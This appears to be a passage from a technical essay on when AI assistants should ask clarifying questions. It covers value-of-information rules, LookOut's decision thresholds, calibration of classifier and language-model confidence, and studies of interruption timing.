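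Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models decide whether to ask a question by estimating the value of information. The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want and proposes a few questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and how that answer would change the probabilities. It then averages the value of its best action over the possible answers and subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. The model asks the question with the highest result if that result is above zero, and otherwise it acts. A designer could account for users who don't respond by adding "no reply" to the possible answers.

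Dong and colleagues object to uncertainty measures because they leave out what is at stake in the task. They also object to confidence thresholds, under which an agent asks until it is, say, 90% sure, because someone has to retune the threshold for each task and each penalty for asking. This second objection applies to fixed thresholds, not to those LookOut calculates from utilities. With one possible goal and a truthful answer, comparing the goal probability with 0.889 gives the same decision as calculating the value of information. The problem arises if the designer keeps 0.889 for a task where a mistake does a third as much harm, because the threshold should then be 0.667.

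A guessing game in *Dong, Hu, Hui, Zhang, Vulić, Bobu & Collier (2026)* separates uncertainty from stakes. The agent has to identify either one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. According to a page of formal notes on the paper, the agent asked more questions about the diseases, although uncertainty alone would seem to call for more about the animals, since there are more of them and the agent starts the disease task with a real conversation between doctor and patient. Multiplying the reward by ten multiplies the value of information by ten, while the information gain stays the same.

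Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use information gain as a training reward. They argue that language models ask safe, generic questions because they learn mostly to answer questions and because the usual training signals favour fluent text. Rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty should teach the models to ask for the missing facts. Calculating the expected gain exactly would require averaging over every possible goal and reply, so they estimate it from sampled questions and replies.

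Their set-up pairs a small model, the clarifier, with an agent that serves simulated customers in τ-Bench, a benchmark of retail and airline tasks. After the agent uses a tool, such as an order search, the clarifier can ask the customer a question. Its reward is how much the question and reply increase the log-probability that the model gives to the text of the customer's true goal. If it doesn't ask, the reward is zero. The researchers trained the clarifier with a simulated customer who gave a detail only in response to a specific question, because a more helpful customer would have let the clarifier earn the reward with generic questions.

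Deng and colleagues tested the trained clarifier with five agent models. They report that the average success rate rose by 3.7 percentage points, from 23.6% to 27.3%, although the five gains they list average 3.4 points. The clarifier asked about 1.2 questions per task. The test had only 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, so some of the individual gains amount to very few tasks. The smallest agent's 1.8-point gain in retail, for example, is about two tasks.

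The comparison with other training rewards is more informative. When the reward was a language model's judgement of question quality instead of information gain, the smallest agent did equally well in retail, but it succeeded in 8.0% of the airline tasks, against 17.3% with information gain and 14.3% with no clarifier. This supports information gain over judged quality as a reward. It doesn't show that information gain is better than the value of information, because Deng and colleagues did not test the latter as a reward.

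The reward also subtracts nothing for the burden of asking. It can fall below zero when a pointless exchange makes the true goal harder to predict, but a question that yields even a little information earns a positive reward, however much it annoys the customer. When the researchers varied the limit on the number of questions, success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell. Too many questions can therefore hurt the agent's performance as well as take up the user's time. Deng and colleagues say that a deployed system should weigh the expected benefit of the information against the burden on the user, as in the earlier comparison with k.

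Li and colleagues also reward information gain, but about the correct answer rather than the user's whole goal. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once without it. A reply that doesn't help the model find the answer gets roughly zero reward, however much it reveals about the user. This reward is closer to the value of information, but it still treats every wrong answer as equally harmful.

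A model cannot learn when to ask from the score, because a conversation without a question has no reply to score. Li and colleagues therefore add a separate bonus based on labels that mark each training query as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. It gets nothing for answering a clear query directly. If b is the probability that a query is ambiguous, asking earns an average bonus of 0.6b − 0.3 and not asking earns −0.3b, so on the bonus alone the model should ask when b is above one third. This threshold stays the same if 0.3 is replaced by any other positive number, and it is the same for trivial and important queries.

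Removing one reward at a time had different effects on the larger of their two models, tested on 1,952 queries about financial tables and text. Answer quality is an F1 score, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one:

| Training rewards | Answer quality (F1) | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain and bonus | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
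| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The model rarely asked questions unless it had trained with the bonus, even when it was rewarded for informative ones. This fits the difference between the two measures, since knowing which question is most informative does not settle whether to ask it. Whether the full system asks too much depends on how much utility the user loses by being asked. Only 16% of the queries in this data set are ambiguous, so if the test queries have the same mix, about three in five of the model's questions were about queries that were already clear. In the calendar example, each of those questions would lower the user's utility by 0.1 without any benefit.

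Both training methods also depended on simulated users who knew what they wanted. Li and colleagues note that their simulated users cooperated and could answer accurately, and that noisy or human replies remain to be studied. Deng and colleagues leave incomplete and ambiguous replies to future work. These results therefore don't show how silence or wrong answers affect the thresholds.

### Do people ask more when mistakes are costly?

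People may not ask when the value of information is high, even if that is the rational policy. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people ask more when they are uncertain and whether uncertainty matters more when the alternatives to asking risk a larger loss. They combined the two factors in a measure called expected regret, the average loss from taking the best available action now instead of choosing with full information, which equals the value of information from a truthful answer.

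In the first experiment, 125 online participants each responded to four short scenarios. In one, a customer walks into a bar and asks, "What drinks do you have?" The participant could list everything, mention only one type of drink, such as the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied the uncertainty by saying either that customers were equally likely to want each type or that they almost certainly wanted one type in particular. They varied the length of a full answer by putting either two or four drinks of each type on the menu.

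With the long menu, the odds that participants asked a question were nearly five times as high when they were uncertain about what the customer wanted. With the short menu, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Uncertain participants with the short menu more often listed everything instead.

The model that Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted to these answers explains the pattern. It gives the right partial answer a utility of 1, the wrong one 0, and the full list 1 minus a penalty for reciting it. The fitted penalty was 0.11 for the short menu and 0.32 for the long one. With the short menu, the full list is the best immediate response in both uncertainty conditions, so the expected regret is 0.11 in both. With the long menu, the expected regret is 0.17 when the customer's wish is fairly clear and 0.32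 when it is not. The model's chance of asking rises smoothly with regret and reaches one half at 0.18, whereas LookOut would switch abruptly from one option to another.

The full list serves every goal tolerably well, and LookOut's week view has a similar role when the date is unclear. A low-effort action of this kind makes a question less valuable because the program can do reasonably well without the answer.

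The fitted model predicted the rate of questions well, and better than versions that left out either uncertainty or cost. It did not fully reproduce the other choices, partly because participants tended to favour whichever type of drink the scenario mentioned last.

The second experiment looked at the consequences of mistakes. Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed data from 118 participants, who read instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take various actions. There was no uncertainty when the kitchen had one closed cabinet, some when it had two and more when it had three. In other scenarios, the uncertainty was about how to do something or by when. A mistake could be as trivial as opening the wrong cabinet or as serious as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

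Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points when uncertainty was introduced, but did not rise further when it increased. Ratings for acting directly fell by about 26 points when uncertainty was introduced and by another 8 when it increased. A higher cost of error raised ratings for asking by 4.5 points and lowered those for acting by 6.6. Both effects were statistically credible, but much smaller than the effect of introducing uncertainty.

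Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and cost interacted in both experiments, but the first supports this better than the second. In the second, uncertainty raised the ratings for asking by 21.2 points when mistakes were serious and by 18.6 when they were trivial, and the plausible ranges for the two figures overlap almost entirely. People rated asking higher when they were uncertain and somewhat higher when mistakes were serious, but there is little sign that the stakes changed their response to uncertainty.

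The researchers also suggest that any uncertainty may be enough to make people consider a question. But a random choice between two cabinets is wrong half the time, so even the "low" condition involved a lot of doubt. A rule with LookOut's thresholds could produce the same flat response if both levels of uncertainty were well within the range for asking. To distinguish the explanations, an experiment would need a condition in which people were, say, 95% sure.

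The participants chose quickly from a fixed list of responses to imagined scenarios, so their choices had no real consequences. They were also deciding whether to ask another person, and their questions may be a poor guide to when software should ask. In *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, Testoni and Fernández (2024) found that a model's uncertainty in a collaborative dialogue task did not match the points at which people asked for clarification. Tsvilodub and colleagues also did not vary the burden of asking, for example by adding time pressure, or record how the person being asked felt about the question, although the burden of an assistant's question depends on the person it interrupts.

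## Where do the probabilities, utilities and timing come from?

The calculations so far have taken the goal probability and the utilities as given. LookOut needed a way to obtain both. It also needed to time its interventions, because a calendar that opens before the user has finished reading is a nuisance even if the user wants it.

### From words to a goal probability

LookOut estimated the goal probability with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns from labelled examples to separate two groups. Horvitz had also explored a naive Bayes classifier, which combines evidence from different words as if they occurred independently. The SVM's first training set contained about 1,000 messages, 500 relevant to the calendar and 500 not.

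Dumais, Platt and colleagues (1998) describe how such a classifier scores a text in *Inductive Learning Algorithms and Representations for Text Categorization*. For each category of news story, they kept the 300 words whose presence or absence was most informative about whether a story belonged to it. Training gives each word a weight. To score a new text, the classifier adds the weights of the words in it and subtracts a constant, so a positive score puts the text on the category's side of the boundary. The training method looks for the weights that leave the widest gap between stories in the category and stories outside it, and penalises any example on the wrong side.

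Besides single words, LookOut's design used phrases such as "let's meet" and details from the message header as clues, according to a patent on the decision rule, *Decision-theoretic approach to harnessing text classification for guiding automated action* (Horvitz, 2003). A message sent only to the user is more likely to lead to an appointment than one sent to a large group, and so is a message about a meeting from the user's manager.

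A score of this kind is not a probability, and Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, points out that a standard SVM does not supply one. His remedy, which Dumais and colleagues also used, is to pass the score through an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

Here s is the score, and a and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples. With invented values of 2 for a and 0 for b, messages with scores of −1, 1 and 1.25 get probabilities of 0.12, 0.88 and 0.92. At the calendar's thresholds of 0.167 and 0.889, LookOut would do nothing about the first message, ask about the second and act on the third. Platt developed LookOut's classifier, so the program probably converted its scores in the same way.

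Dumais and colleagues trained their SVM on 9,603 Reuters news stories and tested it on 3,299 later ones. For the ten largest categories, about 92% of the stories it placed in a category belonged there, and it found about 92% of those that did. The figure ranged from 98% for company earnings to under 75% for foreign exchange. They remark that 92% would satisfy someone searching for information, but that people might want to confirm before a program this accurate deleted important mail. This fits LookOut's rule, which sets a higher threshold when an error would do more harm. But accuracy of this kind depends only on which stories score above the cutoff. A classifier could do equally well on the test whether it rated its best candidates 0.92 or 0.70, and LookOut's choice depends on which number is right.

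### When 0.92 means 0.70

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, users should want the calendar for about 80% of the messages it rates 0.8. Suppose LookOut gives a group of messages a probability of 0.92, but users want the calendar for only 70% of them. The program calculates that acting is worth 0.92 and asking 0.892, so it acts. At the actual rate of 70%, acting is worth 0.70 and asking 0.87.

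The program calculated that not asking would gain 0.028 per message, but it actually loses 0.17. Out of 100 such messages, the user wants the calendar in 70, and opening it without asking gains 7 in total. In the other 30, the user doesn't want the calendar, and opening it is 0.8 worse than asking each time, for a total loss of 24.

LookOut's first training set could have caused an error of this size. Half of its messages called for the calendar, but the share in real mail is probably much lower. Suppose the share is one in six, and the classifier is calibrated on mail that is half relevant. A rating of 0.92 means odds of 11.5 to 1. Before reading the text, the odds of relevance are 1 to 5 in real mail instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds are a fifth as high, or 2.3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.70. Horvitz does not describe a correction, although a designer who knows the real share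 can easily make one. On the uncorrected scale, the program should ask about anything rated between 0.5 and 0.976.

Overconfidence does more harm around the upper threshold than around the lower one. If the program acts when it should have asked, the user can lose up to 0.8, but if it asks when it should have acted, they lose at most 0.1. Around the lower threshold, overconfidence leads only to needless questions, which also lose the user 0.1 each. Underconfidence does more harm there, because a user who wants the calendar and gets no offer is 0.5 worse off than if the program had asked. A designer with limited data should therefore first check whether users want the calendar as often as predicted for messages rated about 0.9 and above.

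### Labels from the user's behaviour

LookOut kept learning after its initial training. If the user opened the calendar or scheduled something within a set time of reading a message, the program saved that message as relevant. Users could set a schedule for retraining the classifier on the growing collection of messages. One version of the design also recorded a negative example when the user cancelled immediately, and a positive example when the user opened the calendar by hand after the program had taken no action.

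These labels require no effort from the user and come from the user's own mail, so over time they should correct the artificial half-and-half split. But the program's interventions affect them. Take the 100 messages rated 0.92 again, and suppose LookOut opens the calendar for all of them. In 30 cases the user did not want it. If the user closes it quickly enough to count as cancelling in only ten of those cases, and the program treats the other 90 messages as relevant, the recorded frequency is 0.90. That is still above the upper threshold, so the program continues to act after retraining, and its records seem to support doing so. The experts in the Lumiere study also mistook compliance for proof of a good guess.

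Inaction can also distort the labels. A user who would have accepted an offer to open the calendar may not bother to open it by hand, and the program then labels the message as irrelevant. This makes the program less likely to offer help with similar messages, so it has fewer chances to record that the user would accept.

Records from manual mode avoid most of this, because the user starts every action. A designer could compare what the program would have done with what the user did. In the automated modes, the program could ask about a random tenth of the messages it would otherwise have acted on. Each question lowers the user's utility by 0.1, so this would lower utility by at most 0.01 per message on average. The answers would show how often the user wanted the calendar, as long as people answer honestly and do not just say "sure" to dismiss the question.

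### Can a language model supply the probability?

A language model can state its confidence about a message that no classifier has been trained on. That number must be well calibrated to be compared with a threshold such as 0.889. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested five models on simulated tasks, including online shopping, household chores and using copies of real websites. At each step, the model stated a confidence between 0 and 1.

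All of the models were overconfident. For GPT-5.1, Matsnev grouped the tasks by stated confidence and measured the gap between confidence and success in each group. The average gap (expected calibration error) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the tasks and the prompt. Even the smallest is slightly larger than the 0.22 gap between 0.92 and 0.70. Part of the measured gap may arise because Matsnev defines confidence as the chance that an action moves the task forward, and a sensible action can still belong to a task that fails. But he also cites Kaddour and colleagues, who independently found agents overconfident, and a survey by Oh and colleagues, who report that stated confidence becomes more inflated as an agent's record of past steps grows.

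Matsnev concludes that the scores can rank cases but should be recalibrated before anyone reads them as probabilities. How well they ranked cases also varied by setting. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1's final confidence was higher for a successful task than for a failed one about 86% of the time in shopping and 85% in household chores, but 42% on the simulated websites, which is worse than chance. Given enough tasks with known outcomes, a sigmoid like Platt's could correct inflated scores in the first two settings, but it could do little in the third, where higher scores did not indicate success.

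A single confidence score also mixes two kinds of doubt. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because there are many similar shirts to compare, or because the user has not mentioned a size. Asking the user helps with the missing size but may not help with the comparison. Matsnev therefore had the model output two numbers. Action confidence covers the next step, given the agent's interpretation of the request. Request uncertainty covers the request itself, and runs from 0 (fully specified) through 0.5 (at least one detail open) to 1 (critical details missing). The model outputs request uncertainty before it chooses an action, and it must ask the user if that number is 0.5 or more.

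To test this, Matsnev removed details from half of the shopping and household requests. An agent that asked about an incomplete request received the full version. He compared the method with two that used a single score, one of which kept past scores in the agent's history. In the table, F1 combines the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete requests with the share of incomplete requests it asked about. The figures are averages over the five models, and the last row gives what an agent would score by asking every time:

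| Method | Shopping: F1 | Shopping: correct decisions | Household: F1 | Household: correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| One score, kept in history | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Separate request uncertainty | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

It clearly helped to separate the two kinds of doubt, but the last comparison, which Matsnev does not include, makes the result look more modest. In the household tasks, the new method made the right decision about whether to ask in 68% of cases, well above the 50% from always asking. In the shopping tasks, it did no better than chance. GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests.

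The cutoff of 0.5 comes from the wording of the scale, not from utilities. The models also used the scale differently. When Matsnev raised the cutoff to 0.75 in the household tasks, F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.07 for GPT-5.1 but rose from 0.72 to 0.88 for DeepSeek-v3.2-exp. A stated 0.6 therefore means different things from different models, so a designer who switches models has to recalibrate.

Stating the extra number may also interfere with the model's task. The average success rate across all models and tasks was 28.6% with one score, 27.8% with one score kept in history and 27.0% with separate request uncertainty. Matsnev attributes the last drop to the longer prompt, but with about 100 tasks for each combination, a 0.8-point difference could easily be chance. GPT-5.1's drop on the simulated websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%, is less likely to be chance.

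These results do not rule out language models as a source of goal probabilities. The models judged whole multi-step tasks, which is harder than judging whether a message calls for the calendar, and newer models may be better calibrated. But before putting a model's stated probability of 0.92 into LookOut's rule, a designer should check how often the model is right when it gives similar probabilities for the same kind of message.

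### Defaults, stated utilities and chosen thresholds

LookOut came with default utilities, whose values Horvitz does not give. Users could replace these utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

Setting a threshold is easier, but many different sets of utilities lead to the same one. The action threshold p* depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit, so the three sets below all give 0.6. The last column assumes an asking cost of 0.1:

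| u(A,G) | u(A,¬G) | u(¬A,G) | u(¬A,¬G) | Benefit of a right action | Harm of a wrong one | p* | Ask between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.167 and 0.889 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.6 | never |

A user who says only that the program should act above 0.6 could therefore want questions about most messages or about none. Setting both thresholds gives the program more information, but several sets of utilities could still produce them unless a question is equally annoying whether or not the user wants the calendar. A stored threshold also stays the same when the user is in a hurry or moves to a larger screen, whereas a program that stores utilities can change the affected one and recalculate the threshold.

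Users may also change a threshold for reasons unrelated to utility. In the Horvitz patent, a user who dislikes errors sets the upper threshold at 90%, and one who has come to trust the program lowers it to 70%. If the threshold reflected only utilities, this change would mean that a question had gone from a tenth as harmful as a wrong action to nearly a third as harmful. But trust is a belief about how often the program is right, which the probability is already supposed to reflect. Someone whose program is overconfident might also raise the upper threshold to 0.976 to stop the unwanted calendars. That would be the right correction if one message in six is relevant, but a designer who interpreted it as a statement of utilities would conclude that the user hardly minds questions.

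Perhaps the most obvious objection to this approach is that people cannot state their utilities. Few users could say whether an unwanted calendar is worth 0 or 0.3 to them, and Horvitz reports no test of whether LookOut's users could. He replies that a hand-picked threshold implies utilities too, and the same is true of any fixed rule. For example, always asking before opening the calendar implies that questions do little harm compared with errors, and never asking implies the opposite.

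This reply shows that leaving out the numbers doesn't avoid the judgement, but not that people can make the judgement well. Someone who adjusts a slider until the program stops being annoying can feel the results, so they may find a better rule than someone who fills in six utilities. The utilities might be easier to get by asking users how many needless questions they would put up with to avoid one unwanted calendar, and how many to have the calendar open once when they want it. Answers of nine and six give the thresholds in the example.

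The user's answers do not have to be exact. If the true value of an unwanted calendar is 0.2 and the user says 0, the program uses an upper threshold of 0.889 instead of 0.857. It then asks about a few messages when it should have acted, and loses at most 0.022 on each. A large error loses more. If the true value is 0 and the user says 0.6, the upper threshold falls to 0.667, and the program acts on messages with a true probability of 0.70. That loses 0.17 each time, as much as the calibration failure did.

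### How long to wait

Even when LookOut correctly guesses that a user wants to schedule something, it can offer help too early. Horvitz had LookOut record how long several users spent on each message before they started its scheduling service by hand. An S-shaped curve fitted the relationship between message length and time well. The time was short for short messages, rose steeply for medium ones and levelled off for long ones, perhaps because people skim long messages. The paper plots one user's data, for messages of up to about 2,500 bytes, with a time axis that ends at ten seconds.

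Length is only a rough guide to reading time. Horvitz's companion patent, *Waiting prior to engaging in action for enhancement of automated service*, suggests measuring only the new part of a message, not the earlier messages quoted below it. The program could also record how many dates the message mentions and where the first one appears. The patent adds a minimum and maximum wait so that an unusual message cannot produce an absurd delay.

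LookOut started with a default timing model based on the user studies. Users could instead set a fixed delay or have LookOut learn a personal model by fitting a series of straight segments to their own reading times. It learned only from occasions when the user started the service by hand, which kept the program's own actions out of the data. But the data could still be biased if it kept learning while the automatic service was on. If the program acts on a message after six seconds, it can record a manual click on that message only if the click comes sooner, so retraining would tend to shorten the delay.

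Horvitz describes two ways to use such a model. One is to make the utilities depend on time and message length. Suppose a message has a goal probability of 0.95 and takes six seconds to read, and that a wanted calendar is worth only 0.8 if it opens while the user is still reading. After two seconds, acting is worth 0.76 and doing nothing is worth 0.425, so a program that compared only these two would interrupt. If it waited another four seconds, the user would have finished reading and acting would be worth 0.95. Time-dependent utilities therefore help only if the program also considers acting later, which is more complicated than checking a probability against two thresholds.

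The other way is to keep the timing separate. The program waits for the time given by the curve and then applies the ordinary rule with fixed utilities. This is much simpler, and if the user closes the message or opens the calendar during the wait, the program has nothing to decide. But the delay depends only on the message, so a user in a hurry waits as long as anyone else.

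## Do these calculations beat simpler rules in practice?

If LookOut's probabilities and utilities are right, its rule picks the best option for each message, so no fixed policy, such as always asking or never acting, can do better on average. A useful experiment would therefore measure how much the rule gains, and how much of that gain remains when the program has to estimate the probabilities and utilities. Horvitz's 1999 paper reports timing data from several users but does not compare LookOut's thresholds with another rule.

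The gain can be small even when the inputs are perfect. Suppose the calendar program receives 100 messages and correctly rates 80 of them at 0.05, ten at 0.5 and ten at 0.95. The table gives the average utility of four rules for this mail, and for mail with ratings spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Rule | Mostly irrelevant mail | Evenly spread ratings |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut's two thresholds | 0.880 | 0.864 |
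| Always ask | 0.819 | 0.850 |
| Act above 0.6, never ask | 0.860 | 0.770 |
| Always do nothing | 0.808 | 0.650 |

LookOut's rule does best in both columns, but it leads the next best rule by only 0.020 in one and 0.014 in the other. The next best rule differs between the columns, so a designer who preferred a simple rule would have to know in advance what mail to expect to choose the right one. Errors in the inputs could easily erase LookOut's lead. The calibration failure described earlier, in which a rating of 0.92 meant 0.70, lost 0.17 on each affected message. If it affected one message in ten, the average loss would be 0.017.

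### Interrupting now or waiting for a better moment

Email alerts are a simpler case than the calendar because the program can only interrupt or wait, not ask. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), first presented in 1999, proposed interrupting when the expected value of the alert exceeds the expected cost of the interruption.

How much an interruption harms the user depends on what the user is doing, which the program has to infer. Horvitz and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a model that combines different kinds of evidence through conditional probabilities. The evidence included the user's calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, office sounds, the software in use, and typing and clicking patterns. The network estimated how likely the user was to be in each of several states, such as writing with full concentration, browsing, sitting in a meeting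 or travelling. Each state had its own value for the harm of an interruption, and the program averaged these values, weighted by the estimated probabilities.

The value of an alert depends on how much the user would lose by reading the message late. A classifier like LookOut's estimated how urgent a message was, and each level of urgency had its own rate of loss. The program then considered how soon the user would check the mail without being prompted:

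value of an alert = expected loss per minute × expected minutes until the user would look anyway

Suppose, with invented figures, that a message has a 20% chance of being urgent. An urgent message loses 10 cents of value per minute and any other message loses 1 cent, so the expected loss is 2.8 cents per minute. If the user would next check the mail in 15 minutes, an alert is worth 42 cents. Suppose also that there is a 70% chance the user is concentrating, and that an interruption costs 50 cents if they are and 5 cents if they aren't. The expected cost is then 36.5 cents, so the program should send the alert. If the user would check in 10 minutes, the alert is worth only 28 cents and the program should not send it.

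This is again the choice between acting and doing nothing, but the value of doing nothing now depends on the user's habits. Someone who checks their mail every few minutes loses little by not being alerted. Several messages can together justify an alert that none would justify alone, because one alert about three messages is less disruptive than three separate alerts. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the messages' values can overstate the benefit if the messages all belong to the same conversation.

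A program can also hold an alert until the user is less busy. In *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, Achloptas and Horvitz studied how long the wait would be. They reanalysed videos of two Microsoft employees at work, in which the employees themselves had marked when an interruption would have been most disruptive. One, a program manager, was in this state 20% of the time, for an average of 21 seconds at a stretch. The other, a software developer, was in it 29% of the time, for an average of 202 seconds. They report that a message arriving during one of these periods would have waited an average of 11 seconds for the manager and 101 seconds for the developer.

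These waits are half the average length of a busy period, which is correct only if all busy periods are equally long. Long periods take up more of the day, so a message is more likely to arrive during one of them. The paper's second study allows a better estimate because it recorded 4,803 busy periods among 113 employees over three working days, with a mean of 43 seconds and a standard deviation of 52 seconds. With that much variation, a message that arrives at a random busy moment waits about 53 seconds on average. This is longer than the average busy period but still a short delay for most email.

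Participants in the larger study had defined "busy" in advance with rules based on which program was active and whether the office microphone detected a conversation. The recorded busy periods add up to about ten minutes per person per day between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. This is far less than the 20% to 29% in the videos, so the rules may have missed much of the time when people were concentrating.

Achloptas and Horvitz also derived the best time limit for holding an alert. A program should keep waiting as long as

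loss per second from delay < interruption cost × chance per second that the user becomes free

If busy periods end at a constant rate and the message loses value at a constant rate, the comparison between interrupting and waiting stays the same over time. The program should then either interrupt immediately or wait until the user is free, however long that takes. A time limit on waiting helps when the message starts to lose value faster, for example because it is about a meeting that starts in five minutes.

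With the invented figures, a simple delay rule achieves about 90% of the possible saving. If the user is certainly concentrating and will be free in 53 seconds on average, an immediate alert costs 50 cents, while waiting until the user is free costs about 2.5 cents in lost time. The simple rule holds every alert until the user is free or two minutes have passed, whichever comes first. It costs about 7 cents, mostly because the user is still busy after two minutes 10% of the time. The calculation matters more for the rare message whose delay costs over 57 cents a minute, because the program should deliver it at once and the simple rule would hold it back.

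Achloptas and Horvitz's measurements are good evidence for waiting a minute or two before interrupting someone who is busy. They don't show that a program can estimate urgency and concentration well enough to improve on a fixed delay, and Achloptas and Horvitz did not test the expected-utility calculations on people at work.

### Value of information in guessing games and shopping

Dong and colleagues compared value-of-information calculations directly with simpler rules. In their game of guessing animals and diseases, the agent proposed five yes-or-no questions at each turn and predicted the answer to each one for every animal or disease on the list. It asked the question with the highest estimated value if that value exceeded the penalty for asking. Otherwise, it guessed.

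The model estimated only the probabilities. The researchers set the penalty for asking and the rewards, which were 1 for an animal and 10 for a disease. The experiment therefore did not require estimating how much a real user minds a question.

The simpler rules were to ask a fixed number of questions, to ask until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold, or to let the model decide with a prompt that told it to guess when ready. The table gives results for GPT-4.1. The published scores match a total over ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20, minus the cost of the questions:

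| Rule | Animals identified | Diseases identified | Questions per animal | Questions per disease | Score at a cost of 0.01 | Score at a cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1% | 6% | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Prompted model decides | 68% | 53% | 17.8 | 6.3 | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| Always ask 10 | 60% | 78% | 10 | 10 | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Always ask 20 (10 for diseases) | 87% | 78% | 20 | 10 | 14.40 | 6.00 |
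| Ask until 90% confident | 59% | 65% | 8.5 | 6.5 | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Value of information, cost set to 0.01 | 76% | 78% | 11.8 | 8.1 | 14.14 | 9.10 |
| Value of information, cost set to 0.05 | 74% | 78% | 11.5 | 8.0 | 13.97 | 9.07 |

The value-of-information method clearly beat the confidence threshold and the prompted model at both question costs. It also beat asking a fixed number of questions at a cost of 0.05, but lost narrowly at 0.01, where asking as many questions as possible scored 14.40. Its practical advantage is that it needed no tuning, whereas the best fixed number changed with the cost. A designer who chose 20 questions for the lower cost would have scored only 6.00 at the higher one.

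GPT-4.1 asked about 12 questions per animal and 8 per disease, so these figures also correct the claim in the formal notes mentioned earlier that the agent asked more about diseases because more was at stake. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the other model in the study, asked more about diseases only at the higher cost, with 7.0 questions per disease and 4.2 per animal. The game's limit of ten questions per disease may hide part of the effect.

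GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour when the asking cost rose fivefold, which suggests that it estimated the value of asking at far above either cost. If all 100 animals are equally likely, the answer to a first yes-or-no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so the question is worth 0.01. An agent that looked only one question ahead and calculated correctly would not ask it at a cost of 0.05. But in a sample game that Dong and colleagues print, the agent valued its first question about an animal at 0.26. For a disease, the same calculation gives about 0.67, and the agent estimated 0.6.

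The agent's success with animals therefore seems to depend partly on a mistake. A series of questions can identify the animal even though the first one is worth very little by itself, and by overvaluing each question the agent kept going long enough to benefit from the series. But an agent that overvalues questions will also keep asking when they are too expensive. Gemini-2.5-Flash shows this pattern in a test with five different costs. The researchers tried nine settings of the simpler rules and reported the best for each cost:

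| Asking cost | Best simple rule | Score of the simple rule | Score with value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask 5 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

At an asking cost of 0.10, as in the calendar example, a confidence threshold beat the value-of-information rule. At 0.20, the agent would have done better never to ask. An agent with accurate estimates could not expect to lose this way, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. The comparison somewhat favours the simple rules, because the researchers selected the best setting after seeing the scores. But never asking needs no tuning, and it still won at the highest cost.

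Dong and colleagues say that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Some of these margins may not mean much. For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash scores 8.64 in one table and 7.38 in another for the same game at the same cost of 0.01.

The other two tasks are closer to what an assistant does. In one, the agent saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. With GPT-4.1, the value-of-information method earned the same average reward as always asking four questions, 0.36, but needed only 1.5 questions on average. In the other, the agent had to buy a product after the researchers had removed details such as size or colour from the request. The method made little difference in this task. With a penalty for asking of 0.01, it and the 90% confidence threshold both scored 0.60. With a penalty of 0.05,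 it scored 0.52 and buying without asking scored 0.54.

Dong and colleagues report no trial with people. They also note that their fixed penalty per question is a simplification. The scores would not account for a user who doesn't mind the first question but is annoyed by the fifth.

### Asking first or being corrected afterwards

When users can easily correct a mistake, acting on a guess is also a way to get information. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, included this possibility in their REVOIR method. They tested it on ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The answer is Edmund Gwenn for the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough for the 1994 remake.

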